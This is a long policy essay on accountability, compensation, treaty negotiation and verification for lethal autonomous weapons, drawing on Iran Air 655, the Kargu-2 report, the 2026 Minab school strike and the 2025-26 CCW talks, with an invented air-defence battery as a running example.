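**Command responsibility** makes a superior guilty if subordinates commit crimes that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This rule does not fit errors by an autonomous battery well, because the battery cannot commit a crime and there may be no guilty subordinate. Military doctrine often uses the phrase more loosely. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting manual makes commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war whatever automated tool they use. This gives commanders the duty to prevent errors, but a court would still have to find fault before convicting anyone.

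The best answer to Sparrow's premise 4 is to hold people responsible for the decision to deploy. A commander cannot predict a particular error but can know how often errors happen. The officials who approved the battery accepted its 10 or so wrongful flags a year in advance. People already blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, whether or not the driver foresaw which child would run out. This answer is weaker if the tests were careful and the error came from something that nobody had reason to suspect, such as a new kind of aircraft that reflects radar oddly. The deaths would then be closer to an accident for which nobody is to blame, which can happen with any kind of machine.

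Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that there is no responsibility gap, because an autonomous weapon only carries out the decisions of the people who programmed and deployed it. The Geneva draft takes a similar legal position, holding states and individuals responsible at all times and ruling out passing responsibility to machines. Both seem right about a system like the battery. However, an inquiry might find that an engineer, a tester, a buyer and an officer share responsibility, but that each made a mistake too small to prosecute.

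**Liability without fault** deals with that problem by separating compensation from blame. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposed "war torts" in a 2016 article of that name. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could cause what looks like a war crime without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should pay for such harm. Domestic law already treats dangerous activities this way. For example, a company that blasts rock may have to pay for damage to a neighbour's house even if it was careful. However, a rich state could treat the payments as a running cost. Prosecution would still be needed to deter recklessness, but the families could be compensated without waiting for it.

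### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. US Navy investigators replayed tapes from the ship's Aegis system. The tapes showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identity code, although the crew had reported a descending fighter. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had distorted the crew's reading of the data.

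Without the tapes, the investigators would have had only the crew's sincere but false memory that the aircraft was descending, and might have looked for a fault in the radar. They recommended changes to the displays, whose large screens did not show altitude. Operator error was not the whole explanation, because designers can foresee that tired people will misread an awkward display. The Pentagon did not discipline anyone.

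Iran sued the United States in 1989 at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The governments settled in 1996, before the judges ruled. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of 248 Iranian victims. The families received $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The remaining $70 million settled other claims between the two governments. The United States expressed regret but admitted no legal liability, so the case left open whether an honest mistake of this kind breaches international law.

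### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces retreating near Tripoli in 2020 had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. News outlets around the world soon reported that a robot might have killed people autonomously for the first time.

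The panel had not established that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone autonomously. The sentence in its report covered several kinds of weapon, described what the Kargu-2 could do rather than what one had done in a particular attack, and identified nobody killed by one. The panel's job was to monitor an arms embargo, so it had little reason to reconstruct individual attacks. STM, the manufacturer, had advertised an autonomous mode, but its chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

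Wreckage could not easily have settled the question either. A loitering munition usually destroys its own memory when it explodes, and without a data link the ground station has no record of the final minutes, so evidence is scarcest when the weapon acts alone. To be able to answer later, a state would have to save each munition's software version, mode and target settings before launch. Libya's warring forces had no duty to do so.

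### The school in Minab

The American missiles that hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026 were Tomahawk cruise missiles, not autonomous defence systems, and the dispute about software concerns the Maven targeting system. In September an independent fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which counts against a malfunction in flight. The mission found that US forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there without adequately verifying it, as The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports. It called this recklessness and a war crime, using the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's.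 The US government rejected the report.

No published official finding establishes what part software played in the Iran school strike. The Pentagon's investigators sent findings to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to failures that went back years. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections. Bills in both houses of Congress are intended to force its release.

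The leaked accounts differ on what role AI played. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and Just Security reported that officials had called an AI cause unlikely. Later, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* carries both positions). These accounts are compatible, because software that did not create an error can still lead staff to assume that somebody has checked for it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI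 system decided by itself to attack a school.

Some details are hard to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. It also cites a New York Times report that staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show a school, yet a commercial image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. Resolving this would require the images the staff used.

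Two lawyers have addressed how much the software's speed mattered. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI sped faulty intelligence into decisions and left fewer chances to verify it. Boothby notes that the strike came on the first day of a war that followed a long military build-up, so there had been time to check. Spending an hour checking each of the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours would have taken 125 analysts one eight-hour day. If there were too few staff for that, as reported cuts to civilian-protection teams suggest, the decision to make those cuts is part of the cause.

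### What victims abroad can obtain

The victim's rights depend heavily on where the weapon causes harm. Suppose State A's soldiers were on duty at the battery and debris killed a farmer in State B. If both states belong to NATO, the alliance's 1951 agreement on visiting forces lets the family claim compensation there under State B's law. When the visiting force alone is responsible, its government pays 75 per cent of the award and the host pays 25 per cent. If nobody can tell which ally's forces caused the damage, the allies share the cost equally, so a disputed rerun of the software need not delay payment to the family. The scheme does not cover war damage.

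The family of the neighbour's pilot has no such scheme. It can sue in State B's courts, ask its own government to press a claim, or, if State B is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, apply to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2025 that court held Russia responsible for the destruction of Flight MH17, a Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Russia had left the convention system in 2022 and rejected the judgment, so winning did not bring the families compensation.

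Civilians in an enemy state have the fewest options. Human Rights Watch (2026) states that a government responsible for violating the laws of war owes full reparation, and the UN mission urged the United States to compensate the victims fully, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Neither can compel payment. American law generally bars claims against the government over combat and over harm done abroad. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the government and the companies that built Aegis, and a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992. A family that blamed the battery's manufacturer for a wartime death might face the same obstacle in an American court.

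Iran is nevertheless trying several courts. Its vice president for legal affairs says it has submitted evidence over Minab to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet citing Iranian state media. The European cases face state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not normally judge another state's official acts. The ICJ applied it in 2012 even to claims over Nazi war crimes. A Tehran court has heard the families' claim without the United States appearing, according to *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. Any award would be hard to collect, because the United States keeps few assets in Iran and other countries are unlikely to enforce it.

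Iran also has fewer legal grounds than it had in the case that led to the 1996 settlement. It relied then on aviation treaties, which do not cover a school, and on a 1955 treaty of friendship that the United States has since ended. The vice president also mentioned the ICC. Neither country is a member, but Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction. That would probably let the prosecutor examine Iran's own killing of protesters, which the UN mission called a crime against humanity.

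That leaves voluntary payments. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children, in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon called it a "tragic mistake", as *Mistakes in War* (2024) recounts. It offered condolence payments and punished nobody. The money can help a family, but the government that caused the harm decides whether to pay, how much and what to disclose.

States A and B could also agree in advance to pay compensation for deaths without requiring proof of fault. Suppose their 100 batteries together shot down one light aircraft a year, killing two people, and the governments paid $300,000 for each death. This would cost $600,000 a year, or $6,000 a battery, which is too little to give anyone much reason to improve the software. The allies should therefore also promise the families a copy of the investigators' findings, with only the details that would help an attacker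 removed.

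## Agreeing limits and checking that states keep them

A treaty could set limits before anyone is killed, whereas inquiries and payments come afterwards. Governments would first have to agree on its wording and find a way to check one another's compliance. The expert group that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) spent three years on the wording. On the evening of 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed stopping the clock. The session ended in the early hours of 5 September with an agreed report.

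### How engineering problems became draft rules

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS had rules for most of the things that can go wrong with the invented battery, but several changed or disappeared over the next nine months.

| Problem | Rule in the December 2025 draft | What had happened to it by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee or contain the effects | A ban on use if effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | Still in dispute on 3 September |
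| The system operates too widely | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | The number of engagements seems to have dropped out |
| The system changes its own task | No significant change to its mission without a person, including through learning in use | Apparently kept, with "material" in place of "significant" |
| The target may turn out to be civilian | Use against military objects only | Gone by August |
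| The system is unreliable or opaque | Testing, including realistic simulations | Four new terms came in, and all four went out again |

The ban in the first row could be strict or lenient, depending on what a commander has to anticipate. If the battery's commander had to know exactly which aircraft it would mistake for a drone, the ban would outlaw every autonomous weapon, including Phalanx. If a yearly average error rate were enough, the battery could pass even if nobody knew how it behaved in snow. The sensible reading is in between, and requires the commander to know what kinds of object the battery may hit by mistake in that day's conditions, and roughly how often. The battery would then pass on a clear day but fail in a blizzard until the allies had tested it in one.

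The American delegation called the ban unclear. A United Nations transcript shows that the delegation accepted the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but not a new prohibition on top of the existing ones. The ICRC considered the ban essential because it spells out for autonomous weapons what the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks already implies. On 3 September the chair set the paragraph aside for further talks. By the next evening the clause on legal reviews had moved from paragraph 38 to 37, so the delegations had cut or merged an earlier paragraph, possibly this one. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text still restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

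The limits on area and duration fared better. In the version before delegates on 2 September, an observer organisation welcomed the limits on targets, duration, area and "scale", but asked the chair to restore the number of engagements. The chair said the next day that one of the paragraphs on control now followed the language of the group's 2023 report. Omitting the number of engagements is a real loss for the battery. Anyone can check its cap of six interceptors against a log, whereas two governments could argue for years about whether forty launches count as large in scale.

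Human Rights Watch also notes that the final text refers only to humanitarian law, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The text would therefore offer little guidance if a battery on a quiet border shot down a light aircraft in peacetime.

### The paragraph on reliability

The December draft asked states to test their weapons but set no standard for the result. By July 2026 the draft required a system's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Pakistan's delegate explained why all four terms were needed. People can judge a weapon's effects beforehand only if its behaviour is predictable, and they can trust that judgement only if the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. Without traceability and explainability, nobody can investigate the weapon's use afterwards or hold anyone accountable for it.

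Delegations first argued about whether the text should call for "adequately" predictable and reliable systems. The July draft had done so, but the chair removed "adequately" in August because it was ambiguous. Türkiye, which considered absolute predictability unrealistic, wanted the word or an equivalent restored and said that Norway, France and Singapore had made similar proposals. Australia also asked for "adequately" and Britain for "sufficiently", according to a United Nations transcript. Ukraine was content without a qualifier and thought that anyone responsible for a weapon would want it to be reliable and predictable.

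The British delegation also objected to "traceable", which a layperson might take as a promise that investigators can trace a shot back to the person responsible. The British delegate explained that engineers use it to mean that a system's data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, and suggested that "explainable" alone would be clearer. The delegate was right about the meaning, but the two terms set different requirements, and a state could meet only the one for traceability. States A and B can make their battery traceable by keeping its logs, software versions and training records. They cannot make it fully explainable, because nobody can state the rule that the classifier learned.

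Russia complained that nobody had defined any of these concepts, and it offered to work on definitions. The next day, a representative of Nottingham University proposed some. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

On 3 September the chair circulated a new draft that dropped "explainable" and kept "traceable", although Britain had suggested the opposite. It also restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". Türkiye asked for a qualifier before "predictable" as well, and Pakistan replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability, so that dispute was close to settled. But the United States now preferred to delete the whole paragraph, and Israel agreed, citing "traceable" in particular. According to a United Nations transcript, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended the paragraph.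 Switzerland's delegate asked how anyone could comply with humanitarian law without being able to predict a weapon's effects.

The report that the group adopted no longer contained any of the terms. The United States was less opposed to the idea than this suggests, because on 2 September its delegation had proposed testing "to assess the reliability" of these weapons. It wanted the text to tie such measures to particular rules on attack, and it denied that the law contains any general duty to understand a weapon.

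The remaining requirement, according to the chair's account to the United Nations, is that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". Supporters of the paragraph lost less legal force than it might seem, because "adequately reliable" set no numerical threshold. State A could have called 86 per cent adequate and State B could have disagreed. They lost more in negotiating position, because later negotiators will now have to reintroduce the concepts against opposition. Ireland's delegate had wanted to keep the concepts in some form so that those negotiators could carry them forward.

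### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's parties review the convention every five years, and they met to do so in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch treaty negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a mandate to finish a treaty within one year.

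Early on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed on something weaker. The experts get two more years to produce an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews). The conference's president said some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Other reports give the verb as "elaborate". The head of a campaign group called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

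The experts' new mandate goes further than the one for 2022. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), the previous review conference gave them ten days that year to "consider proposals" and elaborate possible measures. Now they are working towards an instrument, and they start with an agreed text. But the group failed to keep the word "reliable" in a non-binding document, and it will find it no easier to put the word in a treaty.

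Support for a treaty has grown since 2021, when 40 states called for new law. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the CCW's parties as ready to negotiate, and the count reached 70 of 128 by the end of the September session. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The CCW works by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a proposal.

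The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so it could start negotiations that no single government can veto. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the full Assembly for a resolution that mainly arranged consultations. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a stronger one in which, according to the Red Cross, 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. Neither resolution is binding. States could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries that build the most autonomous weapons would probably stay away.

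### The case for a treaty and the case against

Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers these weapons in full. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions, that the weapons have great advantages and can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Russia is right about the law's coverage, but lawyers who accept that the law applies still disagree about, for example, when a commander must verify a target, and a treaty could answer that question.

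The United States also prefers national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. It can point to a strong record, since the US directive requires realistic testing and legal review, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. A government that regulates itself well may reasonably fear that a treaty drafted by 128 parties would be worse than its own rules. This argument is harder to accept while the Pentagon has not yet published its revision of the directive.

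Türkiye's delegation went further and said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. China's position is less clear. It supports further rules within the CCW and told the September meeting that it wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the states that wanted new law, but only on the weapons' use, which would leave states free to develop and build them.

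Austria argued for a treaty at the same September meeting. It said that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. The battery is an example of the first problem, because its legality changes when an officer from the other ally takes over the shift. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots had earlier asked the experts to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the section on testing, so that the tests themselves could become obligations.

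The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon, those with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and restricts the rest. One restriction would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon finds it. The invented battery would satisfy this rule because attack drones are always military objects, but it could mistake a farmer's drone that looks the same for an attack drone.

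### Weapons that target people

The Red Cross proposes a ban on any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from the 1997 treaty against landmines. Practical arguments for the ban include that a sensor may miss a surrender, and that police forces or criminals could misuse such weapons outside war. The UN human rights office also worries about misuse by criminals and armed groups, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Stop Killer Robots adds that classifiers can reproduce racist or sexist patterns in their data.

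The ethical objection would remain even if engineers solved all of those problems. In the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force*, the organisation's president warned in 2025 against accepting "a world in which machines can choose who lives and who dies". The objection is that killing someone is so grave that another person must at least have judged that this individual may be killed. Matching a sensor reading to a profile, however accurately, does not amount to that judgement.

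Defenders of the weapons answer that war has never met that standard, since a gunner who shells a trench has not judged each soldier in it. They add that a bomb does the same harm whether or not a human released it. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do, they argue, insisting on a human decision would let more bystanders die for the sake of a principle. A supporter of the ban can reply that the gunner chose to shell that trench at that moment, believing that soldiers were in it, while someone who sends out a weapon to search a valley for two days has not decided about anyone in particular. This is a good objection to the two-day search, but a weaker one to a weapon that watches one trench for five minutes, because its user knows about as much as the gunner does.

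The proposed ban also only partly addresses the ethical objection. It would permit an autonomous attack on a tank, which would kill the crew without anyone having considered them. The Red Cross can defend this on practical grounds, since tanks are easy to recognise and civilians do not drive them. On ethical grounds alone, it is hard to see why people inside a tank should be treated differently from people outside one.

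The practical argument therefore supports the ban better for now, and states would give up fairly little under it. Ships and bases need automatic defences against missiles and drones because these arrive too fast for people to respond, but people usually have time to respond to someone on foot. States with long borders and few soldiers would lose most.

### Declarations without legal force

During the treaty talks, governments also signed non-binding declarations on military AI. The United States launched one in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They commit to giving military AI well-defined uses, testing it throughout its life, and keeping its data and design documents open to audit by their own defence staff. The audit commitment is close to the traceability that the American delegation opposed in Geneva three years later. The most likely explanation is that governments accept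 commitments in a declaration that they would refuse in a text that might become law.

A second series comes from summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. At the summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final commitment. The United States and China did not (Tsagas, 2026, *Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements*).

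Such texts can still shape later ones, though not always as their supporters hope. In 2019 the Geneva experts adopted eleven guiding principles, and in 2026 delegations were still quoting the one on legal reviews. Switzerland cited it to keep the new wording from being weaker than the principle, and the United States cited it to keep the wording from going further.

### Why autonomy is hard to see from outside

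Suppose the allies and the hostile state agree on three rules for batteries near their border. In peacetime, an officer must approve every shot. No interceptor may fly more than 10 kilometres. No battery may launch more than six times before an officer renews its permission. Each side wants to know whether the other complies.

The first difficulty is that the same machine can operate with or without human control. Radio signals do not reliably show which, because software can transmit meaningless signals and pilots in Ukraine steer many drones through a thin optical fibre instead of by radio. Launch speed is a better clue. If a battery launches at twenty separate targets within two seconds, nobody approved each shot individually. A slow launch does not prove that a person approved it, because a programmer can add an eight-second delay with one line of code.

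The second difficulty is that a crew can hide a violation quickly. Suppose the hostile crew uses automatic fire on 30 days a year and inspectors arrive unannounced on four random days. The chance that at least one visit falls on a day of automatic fire is 29 per cent. But the chance of detecting the violation is close to zero in practice, because the crew can change the setting back while the inspectors show their passes at the gate.

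An inspector who could read an air-defence battery's software well enough to confirm that it waits for an officer before firing might also learn which objects it ignores. A hostile state could then build drones that the battery would let through. This worries honest governments as much as dishonest ones, so a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating.

### Tamper-evident records

The most promising method lets states keep their secret data to themselves. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme of this kind in 2013. Each battery keeps a record of every engagement: the time, the sensor data, the target and the officer's approval. A computer calculates a digital fingerprint of each record, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. The state hands over only this last fingerprint, perhaps once a day. It reveals nothing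 about the records, as long as each record contains a random number to stop an opponent from guessing the contents.

After a disputed shot, the state discloses only the record of that shot. The other side recalculates the chain of fingerprints from that record up to the one it already holds. For 10,000 records the chain has 14 steps, because each step halves the number of fingerprints remaining. If anyone has altered the record since the other side received its fingerprint, the two will not match.

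Digital fingerprints of the logs would expose a government that rewrote them after an incident. They would also expose a missing entry if the other side's radar had detected the launch. They would not expose an entry that was false from the start, such as "approved by duty officer" written by a program without any officer's approval, because the fingerprint would still match. Personal key cards and a camera in the control room would make false entries harder to create and require more people to keep quiet about them.

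### Inspections after an incident, and test demonstrations

Inspectors who arrive after a wrongful shot can compare the wreckage with the records, question the crew separately and look for written orders. They may learn more from a lieutenant who admits that the crew left the battery on automatic every night than from the source code. But they learn only about violations that led to an accident. If the hostile battery always ignored the approval rule and fired at 0.1 per cent of the 500 harmless objects it met each year, an average of two years would pass before the first wrongful shot.

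Officers from the other side could watch a test and see that the battery holds its fire until someone approves, and that its interceptor destroys itself at 10 kilometres. The test would show that the battery can obey the rules, which is useful if they had suspected that it was built without an approval step, but not how it behaves after they leave. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers discovered this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent here is to watch the battery in ordinary service, which each side's radar already does.

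### Turning software limits into hardware limits

Satellites and inspectors are good at counting objects, so the two sides could replace some of the rules about software with rules about equipment.

| Limit | Equipment that would enforce it | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A power pack that lasts 100 seconds | The size of the pack, and how far interceptors fly in tests |
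| Number of engagements | Six launch tubes, with no reloads on site | Tubes and supply vehicles on satellite images |
| Duration | None that is practical | The hours when the radar transmits |
| Types of target | None | Nothing useful |
| Human approval | None | Only impossibly fast firing |

With a 100-second pack, an interceptor flying at 80 metres a second with a tailwind of 15 covers 9.5 kilometres. Even if it then glided another 1.5 kilometres, it would land a kilometre short of the border, whatever its software did. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every interceptor. If 10 out of 100 in a store had oversized packs, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90 per cent of the time. The army could still hide larger packs elsewhere and fit them before an attack, but making, storing and moving them would each take time and involve people who might reveal them.

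Campaigners care most about the bottom two rows of the table, which no limit on equipment covers. A visible limit can reduce the damage an autonomous weapon does, but checking that limit does not show whether the weapon is autonomous.

### What chemical and biological weapons suggest

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has some of the strongest inspection rules of any arms treaty. States declare their stocks and relevant factories, and an international inspectorate visits them. By 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, although none is known to have done so. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice, can take up to 108 more hours to let the inspectors in, and may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty.

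A five-day delay is tolerable because chemicals leave traces. In 1992 investigators took soil from a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had bombed four years earlier, and British chemists still found residues of mustard gas and sarin. A deleted setting leaves no comparable residue. The inspectorate may also identify a violator but fail to stop the violations. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons.

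The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed bad meat. No Russian president admitted the truth until 1992. Negotiators tried for years to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of laboratories and companies. Both objections apply more strongly to autonomous weapons, since software can be hidden faster than the fermenters used to make biological weapons.

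Most states nevertheless seem to have complied with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because they gave up little. Germs act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own troops. Armies do not regard autonomous weapons as having so little military use.

### Is an unverifiable rule worth having?

The argument against a rule limiting these systems is that only honest states would keep it. Tsagas calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every state might be better off if all held back, but each fears that holding back alone would help its enemy. A state that weighs only gains and penalties will break a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain to deter the state, and few sanctions are that severe.

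An uncheckable rule can also lead to false accusations. Suppose 2 of 100 batteries break the approval rule, and analysts use clues such as firing speed that flag 90 per cent of violators but also 5 per cent of compliant batteries. They would accuse about seven batteries, of which about two had broken the rule. The treaty might then start a dispute between hostile governments that had not previously quarrelled over their batteries.

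States can also abandon their promises when the threat grows. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland have all withdrawn from the landmine treaty, which Russia never joined, because they wanted mines for their borders.

Supporters of limits point out that states follow many rules that nobody inspects. The CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has no inspectorate, yet armies have largely kept to it. A rule changes what a defence ministry orders, what instructors teach and what a company's lawyers will approve. It also gives an officer grounds to refuse an order and a witness a reason to come forward. After a disaster, other governments can condemn a breach without first arguing about whether the conduct was wrong.

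The stronger argument depends on what an honest state loses if its opponent cheats. Under the 10-kilometre limit, the allies lose almost nothing. They already want their interceptors to stay on their own side, so they should accept the limit without inspection. They could lose more under the approval rule. In a raid of twenty drones, a crew that approves each shot stops four, while automatic fire would use all six interceptors. If the battery held twenty interceptors, sixteen more drones could get through because the allies kept the rule. In peacetime, drones usually arrive one at a time, so an operator can check each one and the allies lose very little by following the rule.

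The two sides could therefore adopt the approval rule for peacetime even though neither can verify it. They would probably abandon it at the first large raid of a war, so the agreement should state which events suspend it. Otherwise, a commander who sees the other side's battery firing at machine speed on the first night might wonder whether that side had been cheating for years.
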